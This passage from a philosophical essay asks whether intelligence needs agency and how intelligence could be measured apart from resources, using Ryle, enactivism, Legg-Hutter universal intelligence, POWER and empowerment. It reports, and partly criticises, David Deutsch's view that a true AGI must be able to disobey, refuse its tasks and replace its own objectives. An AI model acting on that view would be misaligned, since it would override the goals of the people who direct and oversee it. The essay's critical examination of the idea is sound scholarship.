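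Chai and Railton also mention systems that recognise handwritten digits, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. People do not usually consider these systems agents, because they only predict and categorise. Yet they learned to do so very well. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories, so its training depended on experiments by other agents. Another of their examples is a program in smart glasses that guides the wearer through a task. The wearer does the physical work, and the program adjusts its instructions according to what happens. These cases suggest that learning about the world may require somebody to act on it, but not necessarily the learner.

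### Does the need last after the learning?

A mind might need agency to become intelligent but not to remain so, just as clay needs a kiln to harden but stays hard after the potter takes it out. For example, engineers could copy the part of AlphaZero that evaluates positions and use the copy only to estimate which player was winning. The copy would never make a move, but its estimates would be as good as the original's.

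One could object that learning is part of cognitive ability, and that the copy no longer learns. But someone who became paralysed could still learn. She could follow a lecture, notice a mistake in it and work out what the lecturer should have said. She would need other people to do experiments for her, so she would learn some things more slowly or not at all. This is mostly a loss of opportunity, like the prisoner's lack of a library, and does not show that she reasons less well.

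The argument from evolution has a similar limit. It describes how intelligence arose in a long line of organisms, but it doesn't show that each descendant needs agency to be intelligent or that engineers have to follow the same route.

### Ryle on doing things intelligently

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle offered a reason to think that intelligence always needs agency. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that people act intelligently by doing "a bit of theory" first and "a bit of practice" afterwards (quoted in Kremer, *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, 2017). According to the legend, a chess move is clever because of the clever thinking that came before it.

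Ryle replied that thinking about a move is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent performance needed intelligent thinking before it, that thinking would need more intelligent thinking before it, and nobody could begin. So some performances must be intelligent because of how the person carries them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* quote his remark that many activities "directly display qualities of mind" without being the effects of intellectual operations.

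*Rethinking Ryle*, Julia Tanney's introduction to a later edition of the book, illustrates this with an imaginary version of the chef Jamie Oliver who cooks superbly but cannot explain how. A writer watches him cook and writes recipes for Oliver's wife, Jules. To follow them, she needs skills that he doesn't, such as reading, measuring and judging when an instruction applies. The recipes cannot teach her all of these skills, because instructions for following them would need further instructions. His cooking came first, and the recipes summarise only part of it.

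Tanney questions the idea that Oliver follows the recipe unconsciously, because following a recipe is something people can get wrong. Jules might misread it, or follow a bad recipe correctly and spoil the dish. If Oliver cannot make these mistakes, it is unclear what it means to say that he is following a recipe too.

For Ryle, intelligence is a way of doing things, much as gracefulness is a way of moving. A system that never did anything therefore could not act intelligently. Ryle considered it a category mistake to look for intelligence apart from a person's abilities and dispositions. The Philosophers' Magazine explains this kind of mistake with his example of a visitor who sees all the buildings of a university and then asks when he will see the university.

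Philosophers still dispute the argument. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, a cook who knows how to make a sauce knows that a particular method is a way to make it. They denied that she has to contemplate this fact before using it, and if she doesn't, the regress never starts.

Even if Ryle is right, he does not show that intelligence requires constant action. He thought of intelligence in terms of dispositions, and something can have a disposition without displaying it. A glass is still fragile while it sits in a cupboard, and a mathematician is still clever while she sleeps. Relying on dispositions alone also raises a difficulty, because Block's imaginary machine is disposed to answer every remark sensibly, even though it only looks up its answers.

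### Why an agent has problems of its own

Enactivists, who explain minds by how living bodies interact with their surroundings, offer a different reason. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out the three conditions that Barandiaran and Almendros later applied to ChatGPT. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own standards.

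The first condition, according to Barandiaran and colleagues, is that an agent must establish its own boundary, as a cell does by maintaining a membrane. By contrast, the pen, lamp and computer on a desk form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, the observer would need a boundary too, which something else would have to draw, and so on without end.

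Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate their second condition for agency with a gliding bird. The wind supplies most of the energy, but gliding still seems to be something the bird does, because it steers with slight movements of its wings. The example suggests that an agent can act by regulating its relation to its surroundings, even if it does not supply most of the energy. They therefore define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and thereby helps to sustain itself. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live* that the three conditions do not mention being alive, so something other than an organism might meet them.

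This defines agency, but a conclusion about intelligence requires another step. Intelligence involves solving problems, and something is a problem only if things can go well or badly for someone or something. A lack of sugar is a problem for a bacterium because it will die without food, but not for a stone, which doesn't need any. If only agents have standards of their own, a system without agency has no problems of its own to be intelligent about.

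The weak point is the phrase "of its own". An accountant can work intelligently on a client's tax problem even if she doesn't care how it turns out. She is an agent in the rest of her life, but her work seems to be intelligent because of how she handles the figures. A machine might similarly reason well about problems that matter only to its users. Barandiaran himself apparently accepts this, since he and Almendros describe language models as intelligence without agency.

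In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he developed it with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If they are right, and intelligence requires agency, then Claude showed no intelligence in its work on the proof.

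Someone who finds this implausible could say that Claude is an agent after all, or give up the claim that intelligence requires agency. They could also treat Alpöge and Claude together as one agent. Tomczyk argues that some systems made up of people and machines can count as autonomous agents on the enactive account. But one can still ask which of the two did which part of the reasoning, and Claude would have to get some of the credit.

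### Is silent thought an action?

When the prisoner plays chess in her head, nobody watching can tell that she is doing anything. Ryle still regarded silent thinking as something people do, and can do carefully or carelessly. He also held that people learn to talk to themselves silently only after they learn to talk aloud, so that private thought grows out of public action.

If silent thought counts as action, then anything that directs its own reasoning is to that extent an agent. This makes it easy to defend the claim that intelligence requires agency, but the claim then requires little of an intelligent system. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is meant not to be an agent, yet it would count as one if it chose which calculation to do next.

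If silent thought does not count as action, the claim that intelligence depends on agency is stronger but harder to believe. Suppose two people lie in bed and work out the same proof by the same steps. One could get up and write it down, while the other is completely paralysed. It would be strange to call only the first intelligent.

A defender could say that intelligence requires only a disposition to act, which a mind can have even when something prevents it from acting. The paralysed person has this disposition because she would write down the proof if her body allowed it. The main counterexamples left would be creatures with no such disposition, like Strawson's Weather Watchers, and philosophers disagree about whether they are possible. This is probably the best version of the claim that intelligence requires agency at all times, but it doesn't tie intelligence to how much a mind can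 bring about.

### Deutsch on choosing one's own problems

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, defends the claim about general intelligence. In "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, he argues that the ability to create new explanations distinguishes people. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A program with the same ability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and Deutsch would regard it as a person.

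Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, contrasts an AGI with a chess program. Since Alan Turing designed one in 1948, he writes, programmers have improved chess programs by restricting them more and more to considering moves likely to lead to a win. An AGI could learn to win, but it could also decide to play the most interesting move instead, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch calls existing programs Totally Obedient Morons and says that researchers should aim for a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

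Deutsch argues that nobody can list in advance the ideas that might explain something no one yet understands, and that no fixed test identifies the right explanation. People searching for one therefore have to revise their questions, and their idea of a good answer, as they go. He calls objectives "ideas like any others", which a mind has to be able to criticise and replace. In his view, a program that cannot question its objective cannot reach some of the ideas it may need.

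Readers on LessWrong discussed the earlier essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One objected that creativity is just a search guided by experience with similar problems. Another replied that this was correct but unhelpful, like saying that dark matter is "just physics". Deutsch agrees that the quest for understanding is a kind of search, but denies that it has a predetermined objective.

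The argument better supports the claim that intelligence requires the ability to revise questions than the claim that it requires the ability to refuse them. Suppose an observatory asks an astronomer to find the unseen matter that makes galaxies rotate so fast. She may conclude that there is no such matter and that the theory of gravity is wrong. She has replaced the question with a better one, which takes independence of mind, but she is still working on the problem her employer cares about. She could do this without being able to abandon astronomy for painting. Chai and Railton similarly describe AI agents as forming their own plans and intermediate goals while people mostly set the final goals.

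Deutsch's account of prehistory also raises a difficulty for him. He believes that early human cultures suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that adults could not aspire to change anything. Yet these people learned languages and complicated skills, which in his view requires guessing at explanations of what others are doing. So they were creative in one way, despite having almost no freedom to choose their own problems. Deutsch would answer that their creativity was badly impaired, and he cites their near-total lack of progress as evidence. But that answer implies that freedom improves general intelligence by degrees, rather than being an all-or-nothing condition for it.

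### A test or a definition?

Deutsch admits that an ordinary exam cannot test for disobedience. He imagines a school that teaches disobedience and tests it at the end of term, presumably giving extra credit to pupils who stay away. Pupils who stayed away to earn the credit would be doing what the school wanted. Chatbots' refusals are similarly hard to interpret because developers train the models to refuse certain requests.

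In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that the model would also have to explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He said that thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

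Part of this test no longer seems remote. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, proposed a framework for quantizing gravity that physicists are still debating. But VentureBeat notes that human researchers "still set the agenda" and supply the initial strategies. So even if the framework is correct, Deutsch could say that the model did not choose the problem.

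His position combines a definition with a prediction. He says in the Oxford Martin School essay that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would "by definition" not be an AGI. If choosing one's own problems is such an ability, no result in mathematics or physics could show that a program without it was generally intelligent. Others can use "general" for a system that can solve almost any problem someone gives it. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, requires success across many environments, regardless of who chose the goals.

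This view predicts that a mind unable to question its objective will be bad at creating new explanations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against a strong version of this prediction, though Deutsch could reply that proving a theorem differs from explaining something about the world. A successful theory of quantum gravity from such a mind would be harder to dismiss, because it would be an explanation even if a person had assigned the problem.

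### Why dependence is not identity

Even if intelligence needs agency in all three ways, it does not follow that intelligence is the power to act. Fire needs oxygen, but a room can be full of oxygen without being on fire. The sponge larva has some agency and very little intelligence, and making it swim faster would give it more power to act without making it more intelligent.

Ryle's account even makes it harder to equate agency with intelligence. If intelligence is a way of doing things, the same deed can be intelligent or unintelligent. Two kings might sign identical orders and win identical wars, one after weighing the risks and the other on a whim. A measure of power would not distinguish them, because they brought about the same result, but Ryle would say that only the first acted intelligently. Similarly, a stronger wind may carry the gliding bird further, but the bird's skill lies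 in how it adjusts its wings.

The freedom to choose problems that Deutsch describes also differs from the power to solve them or act on the answers. He warns that people might enslave an AGI, or deprive it of the computer it runs on, which he compares to imprisonment or murder. An enslaved AGI might have very little power over its own life or anyone else's, but Deutsch would still regard it as a person and a general intelligence, which is why he thinks enslaving it would be wrong.

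## Whether a measure of intelligence can leave out resources

An enslaved general intelligence would do badly on any measure that counted only what it brought about. Measuring intelligence by results therefore requires removing the contribution of resources, such as money, strength and other people's obedience. If this can be done, the milder form of the view that equates the power to act with intelligence survives, because that power would still measure intelligence once corrected. Otherwise, a measure based only on results will still rank an unintelligent king above an intelligent prisoner, because the king has more resources.

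### Two informal repairs

*What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) leaves resources out of its definition of intelligence by counting only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A surgeon's success depends on steady hands, good instruments and knowing where to cut, but under this definition only the knowing and deciding are part of her intelligence.

McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet say, in general, which kinds of computation to call intelligent. His definition also leaves open whose computation counts. The king's campaigns require a lot of calculation about routes, supplies and weather, but his generals do it. Excluding their work from the king's score requires adding that the computation must be his own.

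Even within one machine, the amount of computation may be a resource. McCarthy noted that chess programs made up for limited understanding with huge numbers of calculations. He also thought that the computers of thirty years earlier would have been fast enough for AI if people had known how to program them. This suggests that two programs could play chess equally well and still differ in intelligence if one needs far more calculations to find the same moves.

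Yudkowsky made resources central to his definition of intelligence. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of October 28, 2008, he recalls an AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this treated the resources a system uses as if they were its achievements. He instead divided a system's optimization power, in bits, by the resources used, so that a general who wins with fewer troops scores higher. He also required success in many domains. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

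Taken literally, the division gives strange results. Suppose the prisoner opens her three-dial lock by trying every combination in order. In the worst case she needs 1,000 tries to gain about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. With a fourth dial, the same mindless method would take up to 10,000 tries to gain about 13.3 bits, or 0.0013 bits per try. Her score would fall to less than a seventh of what it was, even though her method hadn't changed.

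Dividing by resources also favours systems that use very little. One reader of the post imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third grader and a phone that thinks like a second grader with a thousandth of the resources. The phone is far more efficient, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested describing how a system's output on each task changes as its inputs vary, which economists call a production function. Yudkowsky replied that the output may be a hypothesis or a new drug, neither of which has an obvious unit, and that creative thinkers often reach a goal without the usual inputs. Hanson's suggestion still seems better than a single ratio, because it can show that one person does well with very little while another does better once both have a laboratory.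 But Hanson acknowledged that it would be hard to decide which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as a separate and useful property.

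The rat is a good reason not to divide by brain size, but we can't infer from it how to treat money. That depends on whether we count the resources an agent owns or those it uses. Someone who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after being given a million dollars, so the gift would not lower their score on a measure based on what they spend.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, argued that something is a resource for an agent only if using it for one goal leaves less for another. The dying mathematician who wants only to finish her proof has no other use for her savings, so they would not be a resource for her. The commenter concluded that it never makes sense to care how efficiently an agent pursues its ultimate goal. If the commenter is right, we would need to know everything an agent wants before we could divide by its resources.

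### Three formulas

Formal measures take a different approach. They first separate the agent from its situation and then score one or the other.

Legg and Hutter represent an agent by its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in view of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Everything else belongs to the environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards. A policy π has a "universal intelligence" of

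Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

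Legg and Hutter give the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which scores low because it collects a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and very little anywhere else. A simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

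Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, score a situation instead of an agent. They ask how well an ideal agent could do from a given state if it had any of many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(R, s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the state the agent starts in. The reward function R represents a goal by assigning a reward to every state. V*(R, s, γ) is the total reward the agent could expect to collect from s onwards if it followed the best policy. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over being there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step, and E means the average over a chosen distribution of goals.

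Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average.

The third measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into later states. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives a formula for looking one step ahead. With a finite list of actions and states, it becomes

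empowerment(s) = max Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)].

In this formula, p(a) is the probability of taking action a, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads from state s to state s′, and p(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the action is not known. The sum runs over all actions and all next states, and "max" means choosing the probabilities p(a) that make the sum largest. Empowerment is zero if every action leads to the same next state, as for a prisoner in chains. If each action reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that can be reached.

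Unlike the path entropy behind Wissner-Gross and Freer's force, empowerment leaves out differences that arise purely by chance. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment concerns an agent's potential actions, not its actual ones. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge and colleagues, adds that the mixture of actions that gives the maximum does not describe how the agent behaves. A king who never gives an order would therefore have as much empowerment as one who gives orders all day.

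### A clever agent and a dull one

A small example shows how these measures treat the king and the prisoner. An agent needs to get to one of eight rooms, each equally likely to be the right one. It can reach all eight from the open position but only two from the closed position, because the other doors are locked. When the right room is within reach, the clever agent picks the action that leads there 90% of the time, and the dull agent 50% of the time.

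An agent's chance of success is the share of rooms it can reach multiplied by its chance of choosing correctly. For the clever agent in the closed position, this is 2/8 × 0.90 = 0.225.

| | Open position | Closed position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clever agent | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.5625 |
| Dull agent | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |

The dull agent in the open position succeeds more than twice as often as the clever agent in the closed one, so a ranking based on those two results alone would be wrong. If each agent tries both positions, the clever one does better. Legg and Hutter's formula corrects for position in a similar way, because it evaluates every policy in the same environments.

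The other two measures do not distinguish between the agents. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the right room and nothing elsewhere. POWER is 1 in the open position and 0.25 in the closed one, since an ideal agent would always choose correctly. Empowerment is 3 bits in the open position and 1 bit in the closed one, whichever agent is acting. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a version of empowerment that averages over states, but here it would give both agents 2 bits.

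POWER does, however, suggest a better way of dividing by resources, which is to divide an agent's success by what an ideal agent would achieve from the same position. The dull agent in the open position gets 0.50 / 1 = 0.50, and the clever agent in the closed position gets 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.90. These ratios show how well each agent chooses, even though we have seen each in only one position, and we can calculate them without assigning a numerical value to a locked door.

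The method works because success in this example is position multiplied by skill. Now suppose that reaching six of the open position's rooms means following a manual that the dull agent cannot read. The dull agent's chance of success there falls to 0.125, the same as in the closed position, while the clever agent's stays at 0.9. Moving from the closed position to the open one therefore raises the clever agent's chance by 0.675 but doesn't change the dull agent's. The clever agent in the closed position also now does better than the dull agent in the open one. So how much power a position gives depends on how clever the agent in it is.

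Dividing by an ideal agent's success now gives the dull agent two different levels of skill, 0.50 in the closed position and 0.125 in the open one. Both numbers are correct, because the agent has to understand more in the open position. Empowerment is still 3 bits there and POWER is still 1, since the necessary actions are available to the agent even if it does not know which ones they are.

Turner and colleagues discuss a similar problem. A person could choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. The researchers therefore offer another version of POWER that replaces the ideal policy with, roughly, the best one the agent knows about. Their example has five possible final states and an enormous number of actions, but at the last step only one action leads to each of the two states hardest to reach. If rewards are again random numbers between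 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has an average reward of 1/2. The average rises to 3/4 once the agent has learned to reach the three easier states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. The agent's power increases only because it learns, since its surroundings stay the same throughout.

A measure that uses an agent's actual skill is closer to what most people mean by power, but it mixes position with cognitive ability and involves a choice about how to combine different goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies a measure of this kind by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. The measure uses the probability, for each possible goal, that a real, imperfect person would reach it if they tried. It is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, each raised to a chosen exponent.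 A larger exponent gives more weight to reliable success at a few goals.

In the original example without the manual, an exponent of 2 gives the dull agent in the open position a sum of 8 × 0.50² = 2, and the clever agent in the closed one 2 × 0.90² = 1.62. With an exponent of 3, the sums are 1 and about 1.46, so the clever agent has the higher sum. Even a comparison of power alone therefore depends on whether one prefers many doubtful successes or a few nearly certain ones.

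Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that having many available actions can be useless. In one example, a person with four possible goals has three turns and a board of seven switches. Each turn, they can flip one switch or none, which gives eight choices a turn and 9 bits of empowerment in total. But the switches don't affect the goals, and every route to a goal is blocked. Another arrangement lets the person reach any of the four goals but gives only 3.7 bits. Freedom of action, measured this way, can therefore increase while a person loses the power to get anything they want.

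### Does a billion dollars make someone more intelligent?

The researcher Michael Aird raised the problem of resources in an online discussion of Legg and Hutter's informal definition. He wrote that a billion dollars would make him much better able to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but not more intelligent in the usual sense. One of Yudkowsky's readers had made a similar complaint about wealth.

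Someone replied that having a billion dollars is a fact about the world. In Legg and Hutter's formal measure, each environment specifies the agent's starting resources, and the agent contributes only its way of reasoning with them. On this reading, Aird had confused power, the ability to achieve many goals in one fixed environment, with intelligence, the ability to collect reward in many environments.

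Aird answered that a billion dollars would help almost anyone, in any job and any country, at any time from 1900 to 2020, which seems a wide range of environments. The money would certainly help in more of them than knowing when each US president was born would, though people often count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. He added that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the agent rather than its surroundings. In humans, intelligence, charm and strength all depend on the body, so it is not obvious why only intelligence should count.

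The other participant replied that Legg and Hutter's measure evaluates learning algorithms. One algorithm might be more charismatic than another, because it has built-in social skills or learns them quickly, but it cannot be physically stronger, so strength has to be part of the environment. Aird accepted that the definition works with these assumptions, but noted that Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions gives the informal sentence without them.

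Both seem to be right, since only the formula, not the sentence on its own, excludes the billion dollars. The formula does this by treating the agent as a policy, separate from any particular body, but real agents are part of the world they act on. The other participant conceded that the boundary is less clear for real agents. A blow to the head that makes someone reason worse, for example, changes both their body and their policy.

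Aird suggested a different boundary. Intelligence helps an agent choose or develop plans that suit its values, as well as carry them out, whereas resources such as wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. He thought this difference mattered in practice because a well-meaning person with a bad plan may notice the mistake if they become more intelligent, but may do more harm with the same plan if they only become richer.

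This fits the example of the eight rooms fairly well. The clever agent is better at choosing, and the open position gives either agent more plans it could carry out. There are exceptions, though. A prisoner whose guard tells her the combination has a better plan but is no cleverer. A rich person can pay advisers to choose a plan, and a charming one can get experts to do it for free. Aird allowed for such cases by saying that resources provide little *direct* help with planning. But to apply the word "direct", we have to decide whether the adviser's reasoning belongs to the agent, just as we have to decide about the king's generals to apply McCarthy's definition.

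### Notebooks, tools and ministers

Some philosophers argue that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people, Inga and Otto, who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook, so he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that his belief about the address is therefore partly in the notebook.

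Clark and Chalmers do not count every useful object as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts its contents automatically, and wrote them down because he had accepted them. A library that someone visits twice a year fails these conditions. If they are right, a thief who takes the notebook takes part of Otto's memory, not only a resource.

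Clark and Chalmers also cite research on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Players can turn a shape on the screen in about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in their heads takes about a second. They often press the button to find out where the shape will fit. Pressing the button then helps them choose a plan, even though it looks like part of carrying one out.

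Counting the notebook as part of Otto would change his score on Legg and Hutter's measure only slightly, because a notebook full of New York addresses is useless in nearly all of the environments in the sum. The habit of writing things down and looking them up helps in many environments, but that habit is part of Otto's policy whether or not we count the notebook. His score on an ordinary memory test would depend much more on whether the examiner let him keep the notebook.

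Clark and Chalmers also saw no reason in principle why other people could not be part of someone's mind. If the king always has a minister at his side and trusts the minister's advice as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook, the minister's memory might count as the king's. That would make the king more intelligent than he seemed. But even this broad account of the mind separates thinking from other sources of power. The argument would not extend to his soldiers' muscles or the gold in his treasury, since these do none of his remembering or reasoning.

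Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a mind can depend closely on a tool without the tool becoming part of it. We may not have to settle this to measure intelligence. An examiner can report separately how well people do arithmetic with and without calculators. But if only one of two candidates has a calculator, the examiner would be wrong to attribute the whole difference in their scores to the candidates themselves.

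### How much should each environment count?

Even if we give every agent the same positions, we still have to decide how much each position should count. In the example, the clever agent does better in both positions, so it scores higher whatever weights we choose. The ranking can change if we add a specialist that always finds the right room from the closed position, if it can reach it, but picks the right action only 60% of the time from the open position. Its chances of success are 0.60 in the open position and 0.25 in the closed one, against 0.90 and 0.225 for the clever agent. The clever agent wins easily with equal weights, but the specialist wins if the open position has less than one-thirteenth of the total weight.

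The weights given to different environments can also make a measure of intelligence depend on resources. A policy of hiring experts works well in environments that begin with a fortune, while a policy of doing everything oneself works better in those that begin with nothing. Even if both policies are tested in the same environments, giving more weight to the rich ones will favour hiring experts.

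Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, to choose their weights. They illustrate it with a game in which someone points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note after answering yes and loses it after answering no. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A dim player who still hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter want the dim player's luck to count for little. Simple environments have most of the weight, so players who expect simple patterns do better on average.

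*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that preferring simple explanations is useful only where they tend to be true. An agent that evolved in a complicated environment might have habits very well suited to that environment and still score badly.

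Simplicity also depends on the reference machine. On an ordinary computer, describing the rules of chess takes quite a long program. On a computer designed with a built-in command for chess, the program would be a few bits long. Chess would then be among the simplest environments, and Deep Blue's score would rise enormously. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, but they had no fully satisfactory way to choose the machine.

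*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, proved that the score is entirely subjective unless the reference machine is restricted. For any policy that a computer could follow, even one of never doing anything useful, some reference machine gives a score close to the maximum. Such a machine gives most of the weight to environments that withhold all further reward from any agent that departs from the policy, so following the policy is the best choice in those environments.

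The result means that mathematics alone cannot supply the weights. Some weightings are still more reasonable than others, since nobody would choose that machine except to make a point. Anyone who uses the formula has to decide which environments matter, much as the designer of an IQ test decides how many questions should involve words and how many shapes.

POWER has the same problem with goals. If we assume that an agent's only goal is to stay in a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues respond by looking for comparisons that hold under most distributions of goals. Suppose one state offers a copy of every option available at another, plus others. For any distribution of rewards, they consider every way of reassigning those rewards to different states. In at least half of the resulting cases, the state with more options has at least as much POWER. This comparison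 doesn't depend on guessing the right goals, though it gives no exact figure for how much power an agent has.

### What a satisfactory measure would have to do

A similar approach could work for intelligence. If one agent does at least as well as another from every position, and better from some, no choice of weights can rank it lower. Neither the clever agent nor the specialist has that advantage over the other. A good measure would report how each did from each position and show how their ranking changes with the weights, instead of hiding the choice of weights in a single number.

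A fair comparison would require giving each agent the same goals, money, tools, body and time, and repeating the test often enough for luck to even out. The goals have to come from outside, because an agent that set its own could do well by wanting very little. Agents would also need testing at several levels of resources. A test with only the closed position would miss what the clever agent can do with the manual, and if every test supplied a laboratory, none would show who can manage without one.

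A measure like this would leave out differences in resources, though not resources altogether, since every agent needs some to do anything. That is enough to keep the king's army from counting as his intelligence. This is a partial success for the equating view, because the measure still relies on what agents achieve. But it would no longer measure the power they actually have, since the king would take the test without his army and the prisoner would take part of it outside her cell.

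Correcting a measure of intelligence for resources also requires deciding which resources to equalize. To compare two people's intelligence, we would give them the same tools and, if possible, the same physical strength, but not the same memory or reasoning skill, because then there would be nothing left to measure. We treat memory differently from strength because we already regard remembering as part of thinking and lifting as something else. We can't get that distinction from the formulas, and those who separate intelligence from power can fairly say that any corrected measure depends on it.

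## Whether initiative and cognitive ability come apart in practice

In an intelligence test, the examiner sets the task, so a person who never starts anything on their own initiative can still get a high score. This complicates the dispute between the independence and dependence views, because much of the evidence that intelligence can survive a loss of initiative comes from giving such tests to people with brain damage.

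### Patients who wait for a prompt

*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who became strikingly inactive after toxic brain illnesses. Scans showed damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help start and select actions. The patients had normal intellectual capacities and few or no problems with movement, and they became active when someone stimulated them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) gave the condition its present name and added that patients typically describe their minds as empty when nobody is stimulating them.

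In *Empty mind*, Baars (2002) retells several of their cases. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, until his son told him to move. A businessman whose illness followed a wasp sting did almost nothing all day, yet could still play high-level bridge when someone got him started.

In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004), the neurologist Michel Habib describes a similar patient, whom he followed for more than seven years. The patient, a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning, lost nearly all his drive within a few weeks after several very small strokes. "I just lack spirit, energy. I have no go," he said. He never started a conversation with his neurologist, but sat silently until he was asked a question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had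 been thinking about in the meantime, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

The professor's memory and concentration were normal and his general intellectual level was high. But he did very badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which is correct. The examiner says only whether each choice is right or wrong. After 50 cards, the professor still had not found the first rule.

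This failure could mean that losing initiative also harms thinking, at least when someone has to think of possible rules and test them. One would expect this if creativity consists of guessing and criticism, as David Deutsch argues. Or the strokes may have damaged initiative and thinking separately. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* distinguishes people who cannot start thoughts or actions by themselves from people who have trouble working out a plan, and links the two problems to different circuits.

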